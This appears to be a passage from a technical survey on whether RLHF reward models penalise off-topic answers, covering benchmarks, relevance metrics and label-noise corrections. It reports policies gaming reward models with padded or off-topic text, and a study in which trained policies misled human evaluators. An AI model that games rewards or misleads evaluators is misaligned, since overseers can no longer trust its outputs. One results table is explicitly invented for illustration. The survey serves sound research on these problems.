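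The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. On the Neighbor pairs, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose correctly 64.2% of the time when asked only for the better response. Adding rules, such as to prioritise whether a response carries out the instruction, raised this to 78.7%. Accuracy reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and its own answer before judging. Asking it to follow the rules and reason briefly first lowered accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 78.7% with the rules alone, and the researchers noticed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished response. A judge's low score may therefore be partly due to its prompt. Two specialised judges in the Focus results, both called LMUnit, scored about 97%, so language models can do well at this task.

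Training data made a large difference for scalar reward models. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each of two collections of preference pairs. Their best model from 270,000 Tulu pairs scored 71.3% on Focus, while the best from 80,000 Skywork pairs scored 93.7%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu pairs scored only 63.2%. On factual errors, the smaller Tulu-trained model did better than the Skywork-trained one, scoring 74.3% against 62.9%. This fits the earlier argument that the weight a reward model gives to relevance depends heavily on which training pairs test it, and that adding more ordinary pairs may not help.

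### The off-topic pairs in RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench and proposes a way of editing reward models. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories, most of them about law and compliance. Its two off-topic subcategories, Neighbor Drift and Instruction Drift, are LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, renamed. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the on-topic response gets the higher reward, so guessing would give 50%.

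| Reward model | Parameters | Neighbor Drift (134 pairs) | Instruction Drift (92 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 58.2% | 43.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 58.2% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 44.8% | 51.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 90.3% | 95.7% |
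| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 50.8% | 57.6% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 64.9% | 68.5% |

The scores range from 43.5% to 95.7%. The subsets are small, so scores below 50% are not clear evidence that a model prefers off-topic answers. RM-Mistral's 44.8%, for example, is 60 correct pairs out of 134, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Model size also explains little, since both 3-billion-parameter models beat the one with 20 billion.

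Reward models that made mistakes on off-topic pairs did not tend to make mistakes on other kinds of pairs. RM-Mistral chose correctly on every pair in which the worse response reversed a legal burden of proof, while GRM-Llama-3.2 did well on off-topic pairs but caught only 21% of responses that omitted necessary legal caveats. A good average on RewardHackBench can therefore hide a poor result on relevance.

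### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

Some of the difference comes from the choice of models. The main Focus results list only the models with the best overall scores, whereas RewardHackBench includes older and weaker ones. But Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B appears in both, and it scored 96.0% on Focus and 81.4% on RewardHackBench's two off-topic subcategories combined.

The two percentages may understate that gap, because each Focus question has three wrong answers. If the model failed 4% of the questions, it ranked between 1.3% and 4% of the off-topic answers above the correct one, depending on how many of the three outscored it on each failed question. Its error rate on the LLMBar pairs was 18.6%, roughly 5 to 14 times as high.

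The selection of difficult pairs probably explains much of this. Suppose the ChatGPT judges fail on 20% of all candidate pairs, and a reward model fails on only 5%, all of which the judges also get wrong. The reward model's accuracy would be 95% on the full set and 75% on the filtered set. Malik and colleagues did not filter Focus this way. They checked by hand that their method of producing off-topic answers worked, but did not check every example.

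Filtering also makes 50% a misleading baseline for LLMBar. An evaluator that shares the ChatGPT judges' biases will score far below it, because the pairs are the ones those judges got wrong. In tests by Park and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, scored 20.1% on Neighbor and 28.8% on GPTInst. Zeng and colleagues tested two early reward models on Neighbor. The one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9%, and the one trained on human labels scored 38.1%. These figures show how well the pairs exploit a particular set of biases, not how often reward models choose off-topic answers in ordinary use.

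Overlap with training data could push scores in the other direction. Park and colleagues used the GPTInst recipe to make the off-topic pairs in OffsetBias and took some of the prompts from Alpaca, a data set that Zeng and colleagues also used. Training on these pairs helped a judge model mainly on tests of the same design. When Park and colleagues left the pairs out of its training data, its LLMBar accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while its accuracy on two other benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

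A reward model trained on the off-topic pairs in OffsetBias could learn to mark down GPT-4's style without comparing either answer with the prompt. GPT-4 wrote every rejected answer in those pairs, while the chosen answers came from weaker models or existing data sets. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data introduces a bias opposite to the one it corrects. The same shortcut would work on Neighbor, where the off-topic answer also tends to be more polished. It should help less on Focus, where all the responses come from one pool of eight models.

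The Skywork collection that led to high scores on Focus combines pairs from existing data sets. If OffsetBias or similar data is among them, some of the advantage of Skywork's models on both benchmarks may come from training on this kind of pair.

### Contrast instructions

An older test is harder to pass with this kind of shortcut. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pairs prompts that have similar wording but different good answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks what ROM stands for. Under the RAM question, "Random Access Memory" should score higher than "Read-Only Memory". A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the two answers the same way under both questions, so it would get one right and the other wrong. Over many such pairs, its accuracy would average about 50%,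 whatever style it preferred.

The researchers called this measure response consistency. They also measured instruction consistency by keeping the answer fixed and comparing its scores under different prompts. For example, "Random Access Memory" should score higher as an answer to the RAM question than to the ROM question. Training on preference pairs never directly involves this comparison between prompts.

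The tests covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, both close to chance, although they chose the better response in 75.6% of ordinary preference pairs from the same data sets. Further training on contrast pairs greatly improved both consistency scores but barely changed ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have missed both the low consistency and the improvement.

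People scored 82.8% and 81.7%, based on a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples. These scores are far above the models', but they also suggest that some pairs had no clear answer. In one translation example, both German sentences report that an earthquake in Indonesia killed about 410 people, so a translation of one is nearly a translation of the other. The prompt-swapping tests in *Poolwise* showed that later reward models depend much more on the prompt, so the near-chance results describe models from 2023.

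Shen and colleagues also trained policies, which the other benchmarks of off-topic answers mostly leave out. They used questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had also learned from contrast pairs. People then graded the answers to 500 questions:

| What people graded | Ordinary reward model | Reward model with contrast training |
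|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the topic | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness as a direct answer | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Only the change in usefulness was statistically significant. A reward model that was better at matching answers to questions therefore did not produce a policy with more relevant answers, at least by this measure. But relevance was already above 92%, which left little room for improvement.

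An answer counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so an explanation of ROM might pass as a relevant reply to a question about RAM, though it would fail as a useful and direct one. Some of the gain in usefulness may reflect fewer neighbouring answers like this one (grade 2), but the grades do not separate them from vague or incomplete ones.

### Changes to the prompt that should make no difference

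To recognise off-topic answers, a reward model has to notice small changes in the prompt that alter the question. It should also ignore changes that don't. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models for this second ability by altering prompts in five ways: emphasising the main instruction with quotation marks, adding spaces around punctuation, appending a random username or a meaningless web link, and introducing typing errors.

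For each pair of responses, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that the better one wins, before and after the change. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85, for example, is a drop of 0.05. They divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To test for significance, they randomly reversed the signs of the drops many times and counted how often this produced an equally strong result.

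On general chat prompts, the meaningless link significantly reduced the confidence of 13 of the 26 models. The username, the link and the typing errors each significantly reduced the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (effect sizes 0.19, 0.26 and 0.27), even though it scored 98.4% on Focus. These results are compatible because a model can become less confident without changing its choice. The test measured sensitivity to noise in the prompt, using ordinary responses rather than off-topic ones.

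Training on off-topic pairs might increase this sensitivity. Zang and colleagues tested FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and the version that Park and colleagues modified with OffsetBias. The effect size rose from 0.20 in the original to 0.39 in the modified model for typing errors, and from 0.07 to 0.25 for extra spaces. It hardly changed for the username. A model trained to detect small differences between prompts may also react to differences that don't matter, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish this.

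### How a model can pass a fixed test and still fail in training

The off-topic answers in Focus and LLMBar are mostly genuine answers, written by people or language models, to a related question. A policy under optimisation can produce very different text. The summaries of one or two tokens, the stories about something "galactic" and the repeated farewells all came from policies that had learned to produce text their reward models scored highly. A reward model could reject all of a benchmark's answers to related questions and still give high scores to text like this.

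Accuracy also counts every error equally, however high the reward model scores the off-topic response. In the earlier example with the stock phrase, only 1% of off-topic responses outscored the on-topic ones. On a test with three randomly chosen off-topic answers per question, that reward model would be right 97% of the time, better than most of the leading models did on Focus. Yet because of those few responses, strong optimisation raised the off-topic share from 1% to 23%.

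Malik and colleagues confirmed that a reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. They ran PPO with 17 reward models and tested the policies on nine general tasks, where the starting policy averaged 54.1. The reward model that scored 93.7% on Focus produced a policy that averaged 57.0. Six reward models trained only on the Tulu pairs, which were less helpful for Focus, produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. They attribute the difference to a mismatch between the prompts in the Skywork data and those used for PPO. They did not grade relevance separately, so the policy with the lower average may still have given more relevant answers.

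A more demanding test would sample off-topic responses from the policy at several points in training and compare their rewards with those of on-topic responses to the same prompts. The test pairs would then change as the policy learned to exploit new weaknesses in the reward model, but someone would still have to decide which responses were off-topic.

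## Measuring relevance in an optimised policy

To find out whether training has made a policy less relevant, someone has to judge which of its responses are off-topic. Developers often report reward and win rate, but neither identifies those responses.

If a reward model favours off-topic responses, the average reward rises as the policy produces more of them. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the same reward model scores the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, charts the training reward, the reward on prompts from a separate benchmark, and the length of responses. All three could rise while responses drifted off topic. A single score for a whole response can also hide an irrelevant sentence. In an example from *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), an ordinary reward model scored a response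 fairly highly even though its third sentence had little to do with the prompt.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to another model's, so it mixes relevance with everything else that affects the judge's preference. The judge prompt in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) lists relevance alongside qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, but the judge gives only one score from 1 to 10. The prompt in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* lists instruction following as a separate criterion, but the judge still gives a single verdict.

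Suppose the reference policy goes off topic on 2% of prompts and the trained policy on 8%, independently of each other. An off-topic response always loses to an on-topic one, but when both are on topic, the trained policy wins 60% of the time because of its better style. Its overall win rate is then 56%, although it goes off topic four times as often as the reference policy.

### Human ratings

The most direct method is to show a person the prompt and one response and ask whether the response attempts the task. Raters judge quality separately. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' labellers rated each output from 1 to 7 and also marked whether it failed to follow the instruction. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) used two scales from 1 to 5, one for how well the response matched the prompt's intent and one for qualities such as clarity and grammar.

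The wording of the question given to annotators determines what an off-topic rate measures. Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response went off topic or included irrelevant information. A "yes" could mean that the whole reply was off topic or that a good answer contained one irrelevant sentence. Giving annotators a separate box for each of the four grades would distinguish these cases.

Raters also find it hard to judge one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues included mismatched responses as an attention check. Raters reported relevance errors in these responses, but also more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the input. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression that then affects each rating.

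In the same study, a hidden instruction to sound cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters reported more relevance errors as a result. If training makes a policy refuse more often, its measured off-topic rate may therefore rise even when the refusals are appropriate. Raters should record refusals separately and judge whether each one was appropriate.

People may judge answers less accurately as the policy is trained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators judged the correctness of a policy's answers before and after it was trained on a reward. On question answering, 71% of evaluators made more mistakes after the policy was trained with a task-specific reward, and 76% did after it was trained with a general one. On programming, 90% did. The evaluators had not spent less time on the trained policy's answers. The study measured mistakes about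 correctness, and relevance is usually easier to check, but a policy could plausibly become better at making an answer to a related question look like an answer to the one asked.

### A language-model judge with a separate question

A language model can judge the relevance of thousands of responses. It should be given the prompt and one response, without the reward or a competing response, and return a verdict on relevance alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a judge with a separate off-topic verdict, used in experiments that deliberately rewarded dangerous advice to study misalignment. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each response either a danger score or one of five labels: incoherent, off-topic, refusal, inaccurate or hedged. Responses labelled off-topic received a reward of −1, because rewarding irrelevant advice had produced models that rambled.

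The judge that supplied the training reward would be a poor measure of the finished policy, because the policy may have learned to give off-topic responses that this judge doesn't label as off-topic. A different judge should measure relevance. Allowing only one label per response also hides overlaps, such as responses that are both off-topic and incoherent.

Even a fairly accurate judge distorts low rates. Let $t$ be the true off-topic rate, $s$ the share of off-topic responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of on-topic responses that it wrongly flags. The observed rate is

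$$o = s\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

With $s$ at 80% and $f$ at 3%, a true rate of 1% appears as 3.8% and a true rate of 6% appears as 7.6%, so a sixfold rise looks like a doubling. The second formula corrects for this, but people must label a sample by hand to estimate $s$ and $f$. Both can differ between checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in training). A judge that catches most sourdough replies may miss most neighbouring answers, as judges did on Zeng and colleagues' test pairs, so $s$ falls if the policy moves from the first kind to the second.

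For responses that drift (grade 3), the judge can label each sentence instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. The share of irrelevant sentences then shows gradual change that a single verdict would not show.

### Similarity between prompt and response

A cheaper measure needs no judge. An encoder, which is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, produces one vector for the prompt and another for the response. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

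$$\text{similarity}(x,y) = \frac{v_x \cdot v_y}{\lVert v_x\rVert\,\lVert v_y\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. A high score doesn't show that a response answers the question, because a response that only repeated the question would get the highest possible score.

Repeating the prompt can therefore raise the score of an off-topic response. Suppose the sourdough reply has a similarity of 0.2 to the question about the shirt, and the salt-and-water reply has 0.7. If the policy repeats the question before giving the sourdough advice, and the encoder represents the combined text as the average of two unit vectors, the new similarity is

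$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.2}{2}} \approx 0.77$$

The sourdough reply now scores higher than the right answer. Real encoders don't average texts this neatly, but copied words will usually bring the vectors closer together. Removing text copied from the prompt before scoring helps, although a policy could paraphrase the question instead. A reward model may not discourage repetition either. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on post titles used as summaries. The larger model scored a post's own title above a random title 98.5% of the time, but above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time.

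### The Semantic Alignment Score

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* replaces direct similarity with a prediction task. If a response addresses its prompt, a model should be able to roughly predict the prompt from it. The Semantic Alignment Score is the error in that prediction, so a lower score means better alignment.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The language model Llama 3 8B reads the response, and a sparse autoencoder re-expresses its internal activity as a long list of features. Only the 192 strongest keep a non-zero value. Call this list $u$.
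2. A linear decoder with weights $L$ and offset $b$ turns $u$ into a prediction of the prompt's representation.
3. The score is the squared distance between that prediction and the prompt's actual representation $e_x$, which comes from a middle layer of the same language model:

$$\text{SAS}(x,y) = \lVert L\,u + b - e_x \rVert^2$$

The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Responses to the same prompt share its subject but vary in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject. Their proof that style has little influence assumes that a response's representation is the sum of an intent part and a style part, and that the style part is independent of the prompt. But real style does depend on the prompt, since people expect numbered steps in an answer about removing a stain but not in a condolence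 message.

The main test used 300 preferred responses to helpfulness, maths and safety prompts. GPT-4o mini rewrote each one to be either longer or more flattering, without changing its content. The original had the lower error in 87.7% of pairs. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each reached 83.3%, so training on several responses to the same prompt helped more than training on more prompts. Replacing the sparse features with the language model's ordinary representation of the response lowered accuracy to 74.7% overall and to 51% on the helpfulness prompts.

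The score correctly separated chosen from rejected responses 48.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 300 pairs. The researchers see this as a sign that the score captures something other than human preference, which fits the earlier argument that both responses in an ordinary pair are usually on topic. But a score that measured nothing useful would also be right about half the time, so this result can't show that the score measures relevance.

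The 87.7% doesn't show that either. The rewrites kept the content of the originals and so stayed on topic, and a measure of relevance alone would be unlikely to favour the originals so consistently. The result suggests that added padding and flattery raise the error. If training made a policy more effusive, its average score could get worse without any change of subject. The effect may be small. In one printed example, about whether tacos are Mexican, the original scored 0.7713 and a gushing rewrite 0.7767. Across responses, the score had almost no correlation with length.

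The taco example also shows that the score can miss false statements that stay on topic, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Both versions claim that some places call tacos burritos, which is false but still about tacos. The score can make the opposite error with proper refusals, which often contain little of the harmful request and so can look off-topic next to a response that complies. During training, the researchers switched the score off for pairs where it favoured the rejected response by more than a set margin, about 7% of the data.

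The study used the score to train reward models and did not measure how often a policy went off topic. Anyone using it to measure this would first need to see how known off-topic responses score, because a raw error of 0.77 can't be interpreted without that comparison.

### Matching responses to prompts

In a matching test, an evaluator sees one response and several prompts, and picks the prompt that the response answers. One prompt is the response's own, and the others are distractors that provide a built-in comparison. The evaluator can be a person, a language model or a score such as the Semantic Alignment Score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's prompt-swapping test used the same idea to examine reward models. Here, the evaluator stays fixed and the responses come from different checkpoints of the policy.

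With five prompts, guessing gives 20% accuracy. If a fraction $g$ of responses contain no clue to their prompt and the evaluator matches all the rest correctly, accuracy is $1 - 0.8g$. An accuracy of 90% would mean that 12.5% of responses were generic or unrelated. Real evaluators make other mistakes, so the reference policy's accuracy on the same prompts is a better baseline than 100%.

Matching is particularly useful for faults that become visible only across many responses. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The article could score well for accuracy and detail, but an evaluator could match it to its prompt only by chance. The stories about something "galactic" would be a partial version of this fault.

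The distractors determine how difficult the test is. If they are about sourdough, chess and tax, an evaluator will match the reply about teeth to the shirt question, since both mention red wine. Adding "How do I stop red wine from staining my teeth?" to the list exposes the policy's mistake. But distractors that are too similar to the original prompt can share a correct answer with it, and the evaluator would then make errors that aren't the policy's fault.

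### Checking the measures on known cases

Before measuring a policy, a researcher can test each measure on responses whose relevance is known. The table gives the expected results for five such responses. Every row except the fourth uses the shirt prompt and random distractors.

| Response | Careful human or model judge | Similarity | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question repeated, then sourdough advice | Off-topic | High | Correct match |
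| "Red wine stains on cotton are a common and frustrating problem." | Off-topic, because it attempts no answer | High | Correct match |
| Advice on keeping wine from staining teeth | Off-topic, though a hurried judge may miss it | Fairly high | Correct match |
| "I can't help with that", in reply to a dangerous request | On topic | Low | Near chance |
| Advice to iron the stain out | On topic but wrong | High | Correct match |

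The second response is filler, but a judge asked only whether it is about wine stains would have to pass it. A better question is "Does the response attempt what the prompt asks?" The summary ratings that Stiennon and colleagues used have a related gap. Their coverage rating measures how much of a post's important information the summary includes, so it catches omissions but not irrelevant additions. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives a similar definition to a language-model judge, and relies on a separate accuracy rating to catch statements that aren't in the post.

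Similarity and matching can therefore help to find suspicious responses cheaply, but a judgment about the task itself has to provide the off-topic rate.

### A worked evaluation

A comparison across training should change only the checkpoint. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses this design to study a different subject, the tendency of models to pursue subgoals such as gaining resources. It gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of one model, with the same system prompt and length limit. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a judge from another company rescored all of them.

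To apply the design to relevance, a researcher could take 200 prompts not used in training and collect one response to each from the reference policy and from several later checkpoints. Judges would see the responses in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A few responses deliberately paired with the wrong prompts would test whether judges were paying attention. The instrumental-convergence study always used the most probable next token, which makes runs easier to repeat, but sampling at the settings users get is better for catching occasional off-topic responses.

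These invented results show what the evaluation might find:

| Checkpoint | Average reward | KL from reference | Off-topic responses | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0 | 0 | 4 of 200 | 2.0% (0.8–5.0%) |
| Step 100 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 of 200 | 1.5% (0.5–4.3%) |
| Step 300 | 1.6 | 12 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% (1.7–7.0%) |
| Step 600 | 2.0 | 30 | 12 of 200 | 6.0% (3.5–10.2%) |

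Reward rises throughout, while the off-topic rate barely changes at first and then climbs. The Wilson intervals for each rate cover only the random variation from sampling prompts and responses, not mistakes by the judges.

The rise from the reference policy to step 600 could still be real even though their intervals overlap. Both policies answered the same prompts, so the researcher can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose both went off topic on two prompts, only the reference policy did on another two, and only the step-600 policy did on ten. If the policies were equally prone to going off topic, a split of 10 to 2 or more in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a real increase.

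Rarer failures take more prompts to detect. A policy that goes off topic 1% of the time has a 13% chance of producing no off-topic responses to 200 prompts, so finding none doesn't rule out a problem that would affect many users.

Relevance should be plotted against both reward and KL divergence, because a chart against KL divergence alone could make one optimisation method look safer than it is. Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL divergence for policies trained with different penalties. Preference first rose and then fell, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. They also found that, at the same average reward, best-of-n sampling and PPO produced summaries of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Both methods can be plotted on the same chart, since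 the divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 when $n$ is 64.

### Measured changes after training

The early studies that rated relevance, or something close to it, found that it improved. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT followed the correct instruction more often than GPT-3. In one of their examples, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts about other characters, while InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison combines the effect of training on example answers with the effect of the reward model.

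Stiennon and colleagues started from a policy that had already learned from example summaries, which makes their comparison more informative. On 7-point scales, training with human feedback improved accuracy, coherence, overall quality and especially coverage. The share of summaries with a perfect overall score rose from 20% to 45% for the larger model. But longer summaries can cover more, and differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model in overall preference.

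More recent work shows that relevance can fall when the reward doesn't measure it. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write factual answers. An automatic fact-checker counted the claims in each response ($T$) and the claims supported by evidence ($F$), and the basic reward was $F/(T+1)$. This formula rewards padding. A response with two correct facts about a person gets 0.67, and adding 40 correct facts about something else raises the reward to 0.98.

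In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model:

| Reward used in training | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per response | Win rate against the original model |
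|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factual precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factual precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factual precision and a judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the detail bonus, the answers contained more correct facts than before but won far fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The last version added a bonus whenever a language model, considering relevance and general quality, judged the answer better than the original model's. This version kept most of the gain in accuracy and brought the win rate back above 50%.

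The table's last column is a win rate, so the 13.1-point fall under the detail bonus doesn't mean that off-topic answers rose by 13.1 points. The study had no human ratings, and its faulty reward came from a fact-checker rather than from preference labels. Its results support the claim that optimising a reward that ignores relevance can reduce relevance, but they don't show that mislabelled pairs have this effect.

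*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a measure closer to the task. Each prompt had a rubric listing what a good answer should cover, and the researchers tracked how much of it the responses covered during training. Rewarding factual accuracy alone improved the grounding of claims in evidence faster than the other rewards, but rubric coverage stayed at or below the original model's level. Two rewards that combined accuracy with other signals improved grounding more slowly but kept coverage closer to its starting level. Low coverage shows that the responses left out something the user needed, though they may not have replaced it with anything irrelevant.

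## Ways to correct the labels, the reward model and the training loop

A fix for one problem in the preference data may not help with another, and can even make it worse. Randomly flipped labels shrink the reward model's penalty for irrelevance, while systematic mislabelling can make the model rank an off-topic response above a relevant one. Even when every label is correct, ordinary preference pairs don't determine the size of the penalty precisely.

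| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | A noise-corrected loss | A good estimate of the flip rate |
| Scattered, obvious label errors | Filtering, down-weighting or reversing labels | A model that already ranks most similar pairs correctly |
| Systematic mislabelling of one topic | New labels, or a separate flip rate for that topic | Trusted judgments on that topic |
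| Too few pairs that test relevance | Responses from other prompts as rejected examples | Mismatches as subtle as the policy's own |
| A shortcut that predicts the labels | Ties, reweighting, an extra training signal or edits to the reward head | A way to detect reliance on the shortcut |
| A policy that finds new errors | Relabelling, early stopping or several reward models | Fresh labels, an outside measure or extra compute |

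### Filtering and down-weighting labels

The simplest fix is to train a reward model, find the pairs where it strongly prefers the rejected response, and drop them, give them less weight or reverse their labels. This should catch cases like "That's a tough one", a reply labelled as better than a paragraph of study advice in HH-RLHF.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* calculates how well any such method can do with one label per pair. Suppose the true score gap $d$ is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The lowest possible chance of misjudging whether it was flipped is

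$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 0.1% for an unrelated answer that trails by 6.9 points and 45%, close to chance, for a stylistic edge of 0.20 points.

A strict filter also removes honest disagreement. If 55% of people prefer one style and the developer drops every label that contradicts the model, a slight preference becomes a unanimous one. The reliability-weighted method reduces this risk by leaving a pair's weight at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label. The weight then falls towards 0.5, where the pair has no influence, and can continue to 0, which reverses the label. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30%, the resulting policy's win rate did not fall, and the policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The experiment did not measure relevance separately.

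The method's initial estimate of which labels are wrong comes from an ordinary fit to the same data, so the method would fail on the reversed laundry labels, just as Wang and colleagues' ensemble would.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

When flips are random and their rate $e$ is known, a developer can correct for them without finding a single one. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with

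$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen})-e\,L(\text{flipped})}{1-2e}$$

Here $L(\text{chosen})$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and $L(\text{flipped})$ is the loss for the opposite label. The correction was developed for DPO, but it also works for reward models.

To see why it works, let $T$ be the loss under the true label and $F$ the loss under the false one. The recorded label is true with probability $1-e$ and false with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

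$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)T-eF\big]+e\big[(1-e)F-eT\big]}{1-2e}=\frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,T=T$$

The terms in $F$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2-e^2$ equals $1-2e$. On average, then, the noisy data give the same loss as clean data. In terms of preferences, the correction turns an observed rate $p_{\text{obs}}$ back into

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-e}{1-2e}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, an observed preference of 0.74 becomes 0.9 again, and the score gap returns from 1.05 to 2.20.

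In principle, the correction also restores the large penalty for an off-topic response that only one careful labeller in a thousand would choose. When 20% of labels are flipped, that response wins 20.06% of the time, and the correction depends on the difference between this rate and exactly 20%. Even with 400,000 labels on the same comparison, random variation would be about as large as that difference. If the observed rate fell below 20%, the corrected loss would have no minimum and training would keep widening the gap between the two responses' rewards. An excessive penalty does little harm when the response is truly irrelevant, but the same instability can exaggerate other preferences.

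Correcting for the wrong flip rate also introduces errors. If an observed preference of 0.74 reflects real disagreement rather than flipped labels, correcting for a 20% flip rate wrongly raises it to 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. In experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, the corrected loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO or label smoothing.

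Label smoothing looks similar but has a different effect. It uses

$$L_{\text{smoothed}}=(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen})+e\,L(\text{flipped})$$

The plus sign gives label smoothing, which makes the model less certain of every label. Smoothing at 20% would shrink the observed preference from 0.74 to 0.64 and the reward gap from 1.05 to 0.59. Smoothing can prevent a model from memorising individual labelling mistakes, and Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models on noisy data. But even when every label is correct, it shrinks large gaps the most, just as real label flips do.

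Neither loss repairs systematic mislabelling. In the laundry example, only 1.4% of all labels are wrong, so a developer who knew the overall rate would set $e$ to 0.014. The observed preference for the better laundry answer would then move from 0.34 to 0.335, slightly further in the wrong direction. This is true of any single rate below one half, because

$$p-\tfrac12=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12}{1-2e}$$

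The correction widens every gap and reverses none.

*When Human Preferences Flip* instead lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair. If the developer knew that the flip rate for laundry was 70%, the same formula would give $(0.34-0.7)/(1-1.4)=0.9$, which is correct. But the developer can't work out that 70% from the labels alone, because most people might really prefer the other answers.

A small audit by topic could reveal the mislabelling. If careful labellers rejudged 100 laundry pairs, they would agree with about 37 of the original labels, compared with about 82 in 100 on other topics. An audit of 100 pairs drawn from the whole data set would contain only about two on laundry and would probably miss the problem.

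### RRM: borrowing responses from other prompts

Better labels don't help if the data contain no comparison between a relevant response and an irrelevant one. RRM, the training method of Liu and colleagues, adds such comparisons without new human labels. For each prompt, it borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly selected examples, then labels the new pairs by rule:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if labellers originally rejected it.
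- Two borrowed responses tie.

Each original pair yields 14 extra examples. Eight pair one of the prompt's own two responses with one of the four borrowed ones, and six pair two borrowed responses with each other. For the question about the shirt, the salt-and-water reply beats the sourdough reply, and the sourdough reply ties with a reply about chess.

In the toy model, the eight mismatched pairs provide information about $a$, the weight on relevance. They also don't favour any feature of the response alone, because every response is the winner under its own prompt and a loser under others. If 10% of chosen responses begin with "Sure, here is the response:", that phrase is on average equally common among the winners and losers of the mismatched pairs.

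The ties instead train the reward model to ignore polish when neither response is relevant, while the original pairs still train it to reward polish when both are. A weighted sum of relevance and polish can't fit both patterns, but the product $b\,R\,P$ can. Ties therefore favour a reward model that rewards polish only if the response addresses the prompt.

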